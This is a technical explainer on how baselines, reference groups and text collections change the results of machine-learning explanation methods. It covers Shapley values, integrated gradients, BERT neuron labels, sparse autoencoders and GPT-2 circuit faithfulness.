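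Kjersti Aas, Christopher Frye and their colleagues defend the conditional approach for reasons of this kind. The approach is difficult because it requires an estimate of how the missing features vary for each set of known values, and the explanation depends on that estimate as well as on the model being explained. Aas and colleagues make the estimate with bell curves and similar statistical models, and Frye and colleagues train a second neural network.

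In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model on a large set of peer-to-peer loans to predict defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

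The test favours the marginal ranking, much as removing pixels by blurring favours a blurred baseline. The model's log odds are a weighted sum of the features, so a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly how much the log odds fall when the feature moves to its mean. The test does show that the conditional ranking can lead applicants to try to change features that the model doesn't use, but real applicants can rarely change one feature without changing others.

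The second test concerned 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one at each point in the list, because it gives some credit to dropped genes that are correlated with the ones the Lasso kept. But the elastic net, another linear model, spreads its weights over correlated genes, and its marginal values reflected the correlations better than the Lasso's did. A biologist can therefore handle correlated genes by changing the model instead of the kind of Shapley value.

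Credit for unused features can also be useful in an audit. Chen and colleagues used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict five-year mortality among 25,535 people in a health survey. Body mass index got conditional credit although the model didn't include it. The same effect could reveal that a lending model relies on stand-ins for a characteristic the bank deliberately left out, though a simple correlation check might reveal that too.

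*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a variant that credits a feature for both its direct and indirect effects. Using it requires knowing which features cause which. If x₂ causes x₁ in the example, both features get 0.25. If x₁ causes x₂, x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0, as with the marginal distribution.

### Cases with a neutral prediction

The dispute over marginal and conditional values concerns how to combine a case with the reference population, but leaves open which cases belong to that population. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) proposes that, by default, the population should consist of real cases for which the model gives a neutral prediction f₀, the best single guess one could make without knowing anything about the individual case. This is the average price for a model that predicts house prices, and the share of cases in each category for a classifier.

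A model's prediction for the average input often differs from its average prediction. In one of Hentschel's examples, the model is f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, and both features follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average output is 2, but the output at the average input, (0, 0), is 1. The inputs with an output of exactly 2 form a curve that includes (0, 1) and (1, 2).

Hentschel's method averages integrated gradients over observed cases near this curve. If a case's prediction differs from f₀ by r, its initial weight is proportional to

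exp(−½(r/τ)²).

The width τ is small, for instance the fifth percentile of the absolute differences in the data. A case at distance τ gets 61% of the weight of an exactly neutral one, and a case at 3τ gets about 1%. A small correction then makes the weighted average prediction equal exactly f₀.

As with expected gradients, the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the reference, so every reference with an average prediction of f₀ leads to the same total, f(x) − f₀. The division among the features can still differ. For the input (−1, 1), which has an output of 5, the attributions are:

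| Reference | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average input (0, 0) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Neutral input (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Neutral input (1, 2) | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| All cases (expected gradients) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cases near the neutral curve | 2.44 | 0.56 | 3 |

The average input is the only reference here that isn't neutral, so its total differs. The other four each give a total of 3, but x₂'s attribution ranges from −1 to 1. Requiring a neutral average therefore doesn't determine the explanation. Hentschel's method also requires each reference to be close to neutral, and weights the references by how common they are in the data.

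### House prices in Ames

Hentschel tested the method on 2,930 house sales in Ames, Iowa. A neural network learned from half of the sales to predict the logarithm of the price from 80 features, and the method then explained its predictions for the other half. The neutral prediction was 12.014, or about $165,000. A house with the average value for every feature can't exist, since it would lie partly in every neighbourhood, but the network's prediction for it was 11.948, or about $154,500.

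The choice of reference hardly mattered when Hentschel averaged the features' importance scores over all the houses. The scores from the neutral reference had a correlation of 0.996 with those from expected gradients and 0.995 with those from the average house. But the most important feature changed for roughly 17% to 20% of individual houses, depending on which alternative replaced the neutral reference. Any of these references could therefore show a city official what drives prices in general, but the main reason given to a homeowner disputing one valuation might depend on the reference used.

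Explaining 1,000 houses took 1.5 seconds with the neutral reference and 18.7 seconds with expected gradients, but much of the difference is because the neutral reference used 123 houses and expected gradients used 1,000. In another of Hentschel's experiments, on handwritten digits, expected gradients typically needed only about 8% more baselines than the neutral reference to be equally precise, compared with almost four times as many in the example with the curve.

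### Whether neutral should be the default

Hentschel calls the neutral question canonical because every other choice of baseline adds information. The neutral prediction also contains information, because it comes from a particular set of cases. If a bank starts advertising to riskier customers and retrains its model on them, f₀ goes up. The gap to explain is then smaller for an applicant whose predicted risk stays at 30%.

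Researchers also disagree about what neutral means. Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline with an output near zero, while Martino and Tschiatschek aim for equal probabilities. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) takes 0.5 as neutral for a yes-or-no prediction about a molecule, because it is far from both answers. Its baseline was a blank molecule with every feature set to zero, and the model predicted 0.5 for it only after the researchers added blank molecules to the training data. If 10% of a bank's borrowers default, the neutral risk is 50% if neutral means 0.5, and 10% by Hentschel's definition.

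Even Hentschel's two papers on the subject use different averages for classifiers with several categories. The paper on integrated gradients averages the probabilities, whereas *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026), which applies the same idea to Shapley values, averages the logits. The results can differ widely. Suppose a model gives 90% of applicants a 1% risk of default and the other 10% a 50% risk. The average probability is 5.9%, but averaging the logits and converting the result back to a probability gives about 1.6%.

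A case can also be informative when its prediction is neutral. An applicant with a very high income and a recent bankruptcy could get an exactly average prediction because their effects cancel. In the example with the curve, the neutral input (1, 2) has an x₂ two standard deviations above the mean.

When a decision depends on a cut-off, the neutral comparison can give a misleading explanation. Suppose the average risk is 10%, the bank refuses everyone above 5%, and an applicant has a risk of 8%. Relative to the average, the attributions add up to a risk reduction of 2 percentage points, although the bank refused the loan because the risk was too high. Hentschel agrees that accepted applicants are the natural reference for explaining why the bank refused someone. The Shapley paper adds that f₀ could also be the decision threshold. The neutral reference is therefore a sensible default for explaining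 why a prediction is unusual when nothing depends on a cut-off, but many people who ask for an explanation want to know why a decision went against them.

Hentschel points out that the Shapley version still combines features of the case being explained with features of the reference cases, so the mixtures can be unrealistic even though every reference case is real. Choosing a neutral population doesn't resolve the dispute between marginal and conditional values.

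### Other years as the reference

Climate researchers often use another time as the baseline. Higgs and colleagues describe a study in which Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to predict the global average temperature from a map of a given year's temperatures, then explained its prediction for 2022 using three baselines. When the baseline is 0°C everywhere, the attributions explain why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and they are large across the tropics and subtropics. When it is the average map for 1850 to 1880, they explain why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and they stand out over land and the mid-latitude oceans. When it is a map for 2025, they explain why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler than in 2025, and they are all small. A reader who sees one of these attribution maps without its baseline could easily mistake which comparison it explains.

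Nobody has an independent answer to check those maps against, but Higgs and colleagues had one for the Lorenz-63 system. Their integrated gradients and Shapley values both used the average state as the baseline. For nearly all the attribution methods, the sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the physical answer for the same type of reference, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with the physical answer for the other type.

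The explanations matched the physics worst where the network's forecasts were best. The system circles one of two loops and occasionally crosses to the other. Within a loop, small errors hardly grow, so forecasting is easy and a network can do it well even if it relies on the wrong variable. Near the crossing, small errors grow fast, and the explanations agreed better with the physics. An explanation may therefore look wrong because the network learned something other than the physics, even if the network forecasts well and the reference and method are both sound.

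### Background events in particle physics

The natural comparison population for physicists looking for new particles is the background of ordinary collisions. Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, trained a network to distinguish simulated collisions that produce a pair of hypothetical heavy quarks from ten kinds of background collision. They point out that a baseline of zeros makes little sense for this data, because some measurements can never be zero and an angle of zero is a particular direction.

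They compared the zero baseline with an average over 200 background collisions, 20 of each kind. A second version of the average weighted each kind by how often it occurs. To test how each baseline ranked the features, they retrained the network on only the highest-ranked ones. The rankings from both averages led to better accuracy than those from the zero baseline until the network had about 15 features. As the tests on images showed, retraining doesn't reveal which features the original network relied on, but it suits physicists who want a short list of useful measurements.

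The equal average compares the new particles with a mixture in which rare and common processes count the same, while the weighted average compares them with what a detector would record. The weighted average did only slightly better in the retraining test. But the masses of individual particle jets, which barely separate the two classes, ranked among the top five features with the zero baseline and the equal average, and much lower with the weighted average.

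### When the reference group reverses the conclusion

Economists and health researchers often want to explain a gap between two groups, such as a difference in wages or death rates. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition splits the gap into a part that comes from the groups' different characteristics and a part that comes from different outcomes for people with the same characteristics. In its standard form, a researcher fits a linear model to each group and chooses one of the groups as the reference. The explained part is

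(average characteristics of group 1 − average characteristics of group 2) × slopes in the reference group,

added up over all the characteristics. The unexplained part is the rest of the gap.

Suppose the men in a hospital have an average heart rate 2 beats per minute higher than the women. Each extra beat per minute is associated with a risk of death 0.5 percentage points higher among the women, but 0.25 points lower among the men. The difference in heart rate then adds 1 point to the men's risk relative to the women's if women are the reference, but subtracts 0.5 points if men are.

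In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) found this kind of reversal in real intensive care data. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women.

| Reference group | Explained part | Unexplained part | Total gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 2.1 points | 1.4 points | 3.5 points |
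| Men | −0.7 points | 4.2 points | 3.5 points |

With women as the reference, the men seem to have been at greater risk when they were admitted, so a hospital might look at what happened before admission. With men as the reference, the men seem to have been at slightly lower risk on admission, and the whole gap remains unexplained. But the −0.7 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the firmer conclusion is that an effect that is clear with one reference disappears with the other.

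The researchers repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the patients with five kinds of model. At least one of the two parts changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression, 62 with a neural network and 76 with TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tables. When they counted only reversals in which at least one of the two estimates was significant at the 5% level, the numbers fell to 2, 17 and 19. Many of the subsets overlap, so these counts don't show how often the problem occurs in research generally, but they do suggest that more flexible models make it worse.

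Quintero and colleagues also proved that reversals don't only come from small samples. They rescaled the characteristics so that the averages were 0 in one group and 1 in the other, and considered every combination of slopes within a fixed range. The explained part changes sign in exactly half of these combinations, however much data the researcher has. After the rescaling, its sign depends only on whether the reference group's slopes add up to a positive or a negative number, and each is equally likely in each group. In real data, a risk factor for men is usually one for women too, so the two groups' slopes tend to have the same sign. With linear regression, the explained part changed sign in only 11 of the 139 subsets.

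Averaging the two directions can hide the disagreement between them. In the heart-rate example, the explained part averages 0.7 points, the same as if both estimates had been 0.7. Pooling men and women into one reference group means deciding how much weight each gets. Quintero and colleagues advise reporting the results for both reference groups.

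## Naming what a neuron responds to: the effect of the text collection

To find out what a neuron (a single unit of a network) responds to, researchers run a large collection of texts through the network, sort the texts by how strongly they activate the neuron, and read the top ten or twenty. If nearly all of these top-activating examples are about chess, the neuron seems to be a chess detector.

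When a neuron is named from its top examples, the text collection is the baseline. For a collection S, the top example is the text x in S with the largest activation a(x), so it depends on both S and the neuron. Suppose a neuron responds to long sentences. Its top examples might all be recipes for wedding cakes in a cookery collection and insurance clauses in a legal one. Someone who searched only one of these collections would probably label the neuron confidently but incorrectly.

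### Three readings of one neuron

BERT is a language model that Google trained to fill in missing words and released in 2018. Its final layer has 768 neurons, and each produces one number for each position in a text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) summarized each sentence by the 768 numbers at a special marker in front of it. They then looked for neurons whose highest values came from sentences with something in common.

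The top sentences for neuron 221 differed across three text collections, although the model was the same. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The neuron seemed to respond to song titles, or perhaps to that way of phrasing a question. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium or an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber. Among sentences from novels, characters took a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat.

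### Checking the patterns against random sentences

To see how common this was, the researchers used 624,712 sentences from four collections: the Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They picked 25 neurons at random and added 33 random directions, each a weighted sum of all 768 activations. They ranked the sentences by each neuron's activation and by each weighted sum. As a control, they included 29 sets of ten random sentences.

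Two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted any property that at least three of them shared. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
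| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The control matters because people are good at finding patterns, even in random sentences. Counting each annotator's reading separately, annotators reported a pattern in about a third of the readings of random sentences, compared with 84% for the neurons' top sentences. So most of the patterns they reported in the top sentences reflected something the sentences did have in common.

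The top sentences for a random direction, which has no special role in the network, were as likely to show a pattern as the top sentences for a neuron. A clear pattern is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has its own function. The patterns also changed with the text collection, and each neuron had an average of about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Each collection supplied only five to eight sets of neuron sentences, so differences between the collections are less certain than the overall result.

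### Why each collection gives a neat answer

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes, two of which concern the space of activations. First, the text collections occupy different regions of this space. A simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from, using the sentence's 768 activation values. Second, sentences close together in this space tend to resemble each other.

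An example with two numbers instead of 768 shows how these two facts combine. Suppose the neuron is the first number, the Quora questions lie around (0, 0), and the Wikipedia sentences lie around (0, 10). The top Quora questions might be near (2, 0) and the top Wikipedia sentences near (2, 10). Both groups have an activation of 2, but they are far apart in the second number and can be about entirely different topics. Within each group, the sentences are close together and so share a topic.

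To test the second cause, the researchers checked whether a neuron's top sentences were about as close to each other as to their nearest neighbours in the full space. The overlap between the two sets of distances averaged 0.026 where annotators had seen a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0004), but both values are close to zero on a scale from 0 to 1, so closeness may explain only part of the effect.

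A few odd sentences also appeared repeatedly in the top-ten lists. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the lists of 56 neurons. The changing patterns remained when the researchers left out the most distant 1% or 10% of sentences.

The third cause is the annotators. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets, sometimes noting several in the same set.

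### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The study distinguishes three ways a model could represent a concept such as mathematics. If the concept is global, moving in a particular direction leads to more sentences about mathematics from any starting point. If it is dataset-level, this happens only within the region where one collection lies. If it is local, sentences about mathematics cluster together, but no direction leads steadily towards them.

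All three can put ten sentences about mathematics at the top of a list, so top-activating examples aren't enough to distinguish them. The researchers therefore also divided each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest. Chance would produce such a trend for about 1.7% of neuron-word pairs.

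Between 23% and 30% of pairs had a steady trend within a single collection, but only 1.9% had one in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, so BERT does appear to have some global directions. Very common words, such as "can", "is" and "that", had the most trends of this kind, along with the quotation mark. A label based on one collection is much more likely to describe a dataset-level or local concept than a global one.

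### Mixing the collections

One possible remedy is to search a collection that contains many kinds of text. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) used the Pile, a large mixture that includes code, books and academic papers. They studied neurons that help a model predict one particular word. For each neuron, they took the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated it most. Each of their 50 sets of top prompts came from at least two parts of the Pile, and most came from four or more.

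A pattern that holds across several kinds of text is better evidence than one from Quora alone. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text. The BERT results suggest that this is a serious limitation. The ranges of a neuron's top ten activations from two collections overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten activations from one collection were higher than all ten from the other, so a combined top-ten list would contain sentences from only one collection. Separate lists for each collection would show both patterns.

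### What the inactive sentences add

The BERT annotators read only the top-ranked sentences. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) argue in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that this is another reason for the illusion, besides the choice of collection. From the top sentences, annotators can tell whether the concept is present when the neuron is active, but not whether the neuron is active when the concept is present.

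The two standard measures are recall and precision. When the label is used to predict the neuron's activity, recall is the share of sentences activating the neuron that fit the label, and precision is the share of sentences fitting the label that activate the neuron. Some papers use the neuron to predict the concept instead, which swaps the two names. A third measure, intersection over union (IoU), is the number of sentences that both activate the neuron and fit the label, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

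Suppose a neuron is active on 20 of 1,000 Quora questions and there are three candidate labels:

| Label | Active, fits | Active, doesn't fit | Inactive, fits | Recall | Precision | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions a song | 18 | 2 | 162 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Asks what a song means | 16 | 4 | 4 | 80% | 80% | 67% |
| Asks what an Eric Clapton song means | 2 | 18 | 0 | 10% | 100% | 10% |

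Someone who reads only the questions that activate the neuron would choose the first label, because they would not see the 162 questions that mention a song but don't activate the neuron. Choosing by precision alone would give the third label, and choosing by IoU would give the second.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for any measure of how well a label fits. They started from a correct label and either removed a random half of the cases that fit it or added random wrong cases until the total doubled. The score should fall in both tests. Only five of the 18 measures they tried passed both: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the closely related F1 score, and the area under the precision–recall curve. Recall never fell when they added wrong cases.

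The AUROC also did poorly on the added cases, because most neurons rarely activate and most concepts rarely appear. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 texts out of 100,000, and a label fits those 10 plus 10 others. The label's precision is only 50%, but its AUROC is 0.99995, because the 10 wrong texts are a tiny fraction of the 99,990 on which the neuron is inactive.

The sample of texts can also make a good measure fail. Correlation passed both tests on a uniform sample, but failed the test with added cases when half of the sample came from the neuron's top activations. Many studies use this kind of sample because it takes fewer resources, and the researchers note that correcting for the uneven sampling would solve the problem. They also stress that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good measure.

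Better measures still depend on the collection. On the 1,000 Quora questions alone, the second label scores well, with 80% precision, 80% recall and 67% IoU. Suppose we add 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, 20 of which activate the neuron. All 20 are about dated events, and none of the 1,000 Wikipedia sentences is a question about what a song means. The label's precision stays at 80%, but its recall falls to 40% and its IoU to 36%.

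### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now often label the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE is a small extra network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Researchers call the SAE's units features, although they are not features of the input, and use them to describe what a model represents, to score anomalies, and to compare two models.

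An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes the strength of each feature, f₁, f₂ and so on, from a list of activations x. The decoder then tries to rebuild x as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where each d is a fixed direction belonging to one feature and b is a constant. Training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂, plus a penalty for the number or total strength of the active features. In the SAEs that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, fewer than 60 features were active at a time, out of as many as 131,000.

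Researchers choose texts when they train the SAE, when they look for examples that activate a feature, and when they test the label. For neurons, only the last two choices apply.

### The training text decides which features exist

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) minimises the average error over the training text, and the number of features is limited. If one concept appears in one text out of 10 and another in one out of 100,000, the same improvement per text reduces the average error 10,000 times as much for the first. An SAE trained on general text is therefore unlikely to have a feature for a rare disease.

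In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers and compared them with Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs trained on broad text for the same models. The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance in the activations. They had features for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the inner ear, while the features listed for Gemma Scope included ones for the word "often", forms of the verb "get", and the articles "a" and "an".

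The two lists are selections, and the difference between the SAEs is not absolute. The medical SAE also had a feature for negation, and Gemma Scope had one for medical imaging. The label scores didn't distinguish the SAEs, since all the listed features scored above 0.9 in both, and a good label for "often" doesn't show that the SAE has no feature for mononucleosis.

O'Neill and colleagues also cite an earlier result by Kissane and colleagues, who found features for a chat model's refusals in SAEs trained on chats but not in SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text. Someone who looked only at the SAEs trained on pretraining text might have concluded that the model had no internal representation of refusing.

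Before attributing a difference between two SAEs to their training text, researchers need to know how much SAEs trained on the same text differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting values. For an SAE with 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. A concept missing from one SAE's list may therefore be missing by chance. The gain in explained variance in the medical experiment is harder to attribute to chance, because it appeared across models, sizes and levels of sparsity.

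The amount of text also affects which features an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as the same only if both the encoder and decoder directions were closely aligned. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the features met this standard after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. The SAEs trained on less text reconstructed the activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million tokens, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that the features would be the same with more data.

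Ghosh and colleagues also varied how they chose activations for the training sample. One method picked them at random, and the other repeatedly picked the activation farthest from those already chosen, which produced samples with unusually large activations. SAEs trained on these samples got better label scores in 79% of comparisons but were worse at reconstructing the activations. An SAE can therefore be easier to describe but represent the model less accurately on typical text.

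### The texts searched for examples

Labelling thousands of features by hand is impractical, so language models usually do it. In Paulo and colleagues' system, one model reads 40 short texts that activate a feature and writes a label, and a second model uses the label to predict which new texts activate the feature. When the first model was given only the texts that activated the feature most strongly, its labels were often concise but failed to cover the weaker activations. Texts from every level of activation sometimes led to labels too broad to mean much.

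A feature that looks dead because it has no examples in one collection may become active on different or longer texts. For one SAE with 131,000 features, 15% never became active in 10 million tokens of RedPajama, a large collection of web text and other sources. With a version of the Pile, which was closer to the SAE's training data, the share was only 1%. Lengthening the RedPajama excerpts from 256 to 1,024 tokens reduced the share from 15% to 5%.

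van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, labelled and scored the same features separately on the Pile, on another web collection called C4, on Wikipedia and on computer code. For the small model Pythia-160M, the average score on the task of telling active texts from inactive ones stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 in all four collections. But the features that scored well in one collection were often not those that scored well in another.

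The researchers used the intraclass correlation to measure how consistent features' scores were across the four text collections. It is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between features, and it is 1 if every feature keeps its score. The researchers call anything below 0.5 poor. The correlation was 0.41 for one of the eight combinations of model and scoring method and below 0.16 for the other seven.

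On one scoring method, the ten best features in the Pile and the ten best in C4 overlapped less than chance would predict. Poor agreement between Wikipedia and code could reflect a real property of the features, since a feature for closing brackets would rarely activate in an encyclopedia. That explanation doesn't work for the Pile and C4, which are both general text.

When van der Ben and colleagues drew different random examples from the same collection, the intraclass correlation was again below 0.5 for every scoring method, and around zero for two of the four. Much of what looks like an effect of the collection may therefore be noise from the small number of examples. The researchers recommend repeating the random draw before interpreting any difference. The equivalent check for BERT would have been to split the Quora questions in half and see whether neuron 221 responded to songs in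 both halves.

### The inactive examples in a label test

To test whether a label is specific enough, researchers must also give the scoring model texts that don't activate the feature. Most systems pick these at random, which makes the test easy. Suppose a feature is active only on texts about mononucleosis, but its label is "medical text". If one of 50 random inactive texts is medical, a scoring model that follows the label classifies all 50 active texts and 98% of the inactive ones correctly. If the 50 inactive texts are about other diseases, it gets every inactive text wrong. The correct label, "mononucleosis", would do well on both tests.

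*DECODE* (2026) points out that activating examples alone don't test whether a label is specific, but it uses random inactive texts for the comparison. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a harder comparison, using texts on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction is active. A label can then fail because it doesn't distinguish two diseases, even if it distinguishes medicine from sport.

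The active and inactive examples can also differ in ways unrelated to meaning. In a test called fuzzing, the scorer sees texts with some words marked and decides whether those words activate the feature. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined stored tests for 500 features of the language model GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. In 91.3% of the active examples, the text was cropped so that the strongest activation fell exactly in the middle.

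A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on correct and incorrect examples, so guessing gives 0.5. The language models that did the scoring reached only 0.838, which suggests that they didn't fully exploit the shortcut. Still, a high score on such a test doesn't prove that a label is good.

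The paper also built texts without the positional clue. On these texts, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it had the right labels and at 0.013 when the labels were shuffled among the features. The shuffled labels show how well the scorer can do without relevant information, so the gap suggests that this scorer did use the labels.

Another test starts with the label and asks a language model to write new texts that should activate the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found eight features with label scores above 0.9 that none of the new texts activated. Three of these features may have stayed inactive because the new texts had nothing before the relevant words. Some other features responded to most of the new texts and looked easy to interpret, although their label scores were 0.6 or lower.

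## Finding a circuit in GPT-2: what replaces a removed component

A label for a unit describes the texts that activate it. To find out what a component contributes to the output, researchers ablate it. Later layers of a transformer need values from every earlier component, so researchers replace the component's values rather than delete them, and the replacements serve as the baseline.

### The task and the circuit

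Most readers would continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers call this task indirect object identification. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for it, meaning a small part of the network that supposedly produces most of this behavior. It consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Roughly speaking, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

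To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside it and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name was left. This measure is the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (logit of "Mary" − logit of "John", circuit only) / (logit of "Mary" − logit of "John", full model) × 100%.

If the logit difference in favor of "Mary" is 4 for the full model and 3.48 for the circuit alone, the faithfulness is 87%, the score Wang and colleagues reported.

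The replacement values came from prompts that used the same 15 sentence templates but had three unrelated names in each, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name appears twice in these prompts, so they have no right answer. For each template, Wang and colleagues averaged each head's activations at each position in the text over about seven such prompts, and used the averages in place of the real activations.

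### Ways to replace an activation

A component can be replaced with values other than zero or the mean. The table lists five kinds of ablation, with what each removes from an activation and what it keeps.

| Ablation | Replacement | Deletes | Keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | Zero | Everything | Nothing |
| Mean | The average over a set of prompts | What varies within the set | What is the same throughout the set |
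| Resample | The activation on another prompt, drawn at random | The details of the current prompt | What all the prompts share |
| Counterfactual | The activation on a near copy of the prompt with a few crucial words changed | What depends on those words | The rest, such as the sentence template |
| Optimal | The constant that changes the model's predictions least, on average over the task | Everything specific to the prompt | Whatever one constant can convey |

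Every prompt in the John and Mary task is followed by a name. If a head always adds a signal for "name", zero ablation removes that signal. Mean ablation keeps it, as do resampling and counterfactual ablation, though these two also insert details from another prompt. Noise ablation adds random numbers to the activation or to the model's input, which obscures the information without fully removing it.

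In experiments on this task, the alternative prompt usually has the same template but different names. By the table's definition, this is a counterfactual ablation, but many researchers also call it resampling.

A small example shows how much the replacement can matter. Suppose a component's activation is 1 on half the prompts and 7 on the other half, and the model's output is the activation squared, so 1 or 49. The damage from an ablation is the average squared difference between the old output and the new one.

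| Ablation | Replacement | New output | Damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1,201 |
| Mean | 4 | 16 | 657 |
| Resample | 1 or 7 | 1 or 49 | 1,152 |
| Optimal | 5 | 25 | 576 |

The component looks about twice as important under zero ablation as under optimal ablation. The damage from counterfactual ablation depends on how the prompts are paired. If changing the crucial words never changes this activation, the damage is 0, and if it always switches the activation between 1 and 7, the damage is 2,304.

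### How the score of 87% moved

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the same circuit while varying the details of the test. When they replaced each activation with one from a single three-name prompt instead of an average over many, the scores fell. The drop was statistically significant when they ablated whole heads (p = 0.00001), but not when they ablated the links between heads.

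The circuit also scored higher the more three-name prompts went into the average. Both results make sense if resampling is seen as mean ablation with only one prompt in the average. An average over a few prompts still contains traces of their particular names, and these traces fade as more prompts are added. In the example with the squares, the expected damage is 1,152 with one prompt in the average, 904.5 with two and close to 657 with very many.

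Another choice is whether to ablate whole components or the links between them. Later components read what earlier ones added to the residual stream, so one can draw the network as links from earlier components to later ones. Ablating a head changes what all later components receive from it, while ablating a link changes what only one of them receives. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of links but tested it by ablating whole heads.

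When Miller and colleagues ablated the links outside the circuit instead, the scores were much higher. The version closest to the original claim ablated links and used the token positions that the circuit specifies, and its median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit gives the right name a larger lead than the full model does, so the omitted links must normally reduce that lead. Scores fell again when the researchers ablated at all token positions, including those where the circuit is supposed to operate.

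The order of the arithmetic also affected the circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit for the right name is higher than for the wrong one by 1 on one prompt and by 5 on another, while the circuit's differences are 2 and 3. Averaging the differences first gives 2.5/3, or 83%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 200% and 60%, which average to 130%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and computing percentages first gave substantially higher scores. The per-prompt percentages also show how much the circuit's performance varies. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes can occur when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

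A careful researcher might make any of these choices. Miller and colleagues found that no two of seven earlier studies of language models had used the same combination. Some studies ran the test in reverse, giving the model the altered prompt and restoring the circuit's original activations. This is a weaker test of whether the circuit is enough on its own, because information from the original prompt can travel from the circuit's components through links outside the circuit.

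### A link that carries only position

Nobody knows GPT-2's true circuit, so it is hard to say which test is right. Miller and colleagues therefore turned to X-Proportion, a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a short program rather than learned in training. At each position in a text, it outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For the text y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5.

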